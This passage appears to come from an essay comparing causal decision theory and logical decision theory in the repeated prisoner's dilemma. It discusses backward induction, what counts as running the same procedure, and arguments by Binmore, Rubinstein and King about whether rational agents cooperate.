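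This jump is easier to accept, because it happens where the risk of losing 1 point balances the chance of gaining 100. Where it happens also depends on the stakes, whereas causal reasoners with full common knowledge never cooperate, whatever the stakes or the number of rounds. But a causal reasoner who has some doubt also weighs the stakes in this way, so this advantage isn't unique to LDT.

LDT is also sensitive to what counts as the same procedure, so its supporters face much the same questions as Rubinstein about who decides this and when. Suppose your copy was made this morning and has since read Binmore on the fallacy of the twins. LDT recommends cooperating if you draw a graph with one node for the output of both your procedures, and defecting if you draw two unconnected nodes. You could assign a probability to each graph, but LDT as it stands has no rule for how much your copy's reading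 should change those probabilities. Someone who already thinks that you should cooperate can draw one node, just as someone who has already seen people cooperate can choose the open-ended game.

King reaches the same problem by a different argument. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the idea of perfectly rational players with unlimited computing power as incoherent, and grants that the result for limited players could depend on exactly how much power each has. King then assumes that the limits are very high and that both players will still choose alike. This is a strong assumption, because if Ann can work out Bob's move before she makes her own, and Bob can't do the same for her, they may not be following the same procedure.

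Neither theory is at fault merely for having these sensitivities. Causal reasoners cooperate for the sake of later rounds, so they should care when the rounds will end. LDT followers should care how strongly the other player's choice depends on theirs, because that dependence is their reason to cooperate. The scale of the effect does seem wrong in the causal case, since under full common knowledge a possible gain of 1 point in round 100 leads each player to lose 100 points. LDT has no such chain reaction between copies.

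On the other hand, players can look up the number of rounds if they disagree about it, but they have no agreed way to find out whether they follow the same procedure unless they are exact copies. For two strangers who only seem to think alike, applying CDT with uncertainty about the other player is therefore easier than applying LDT.
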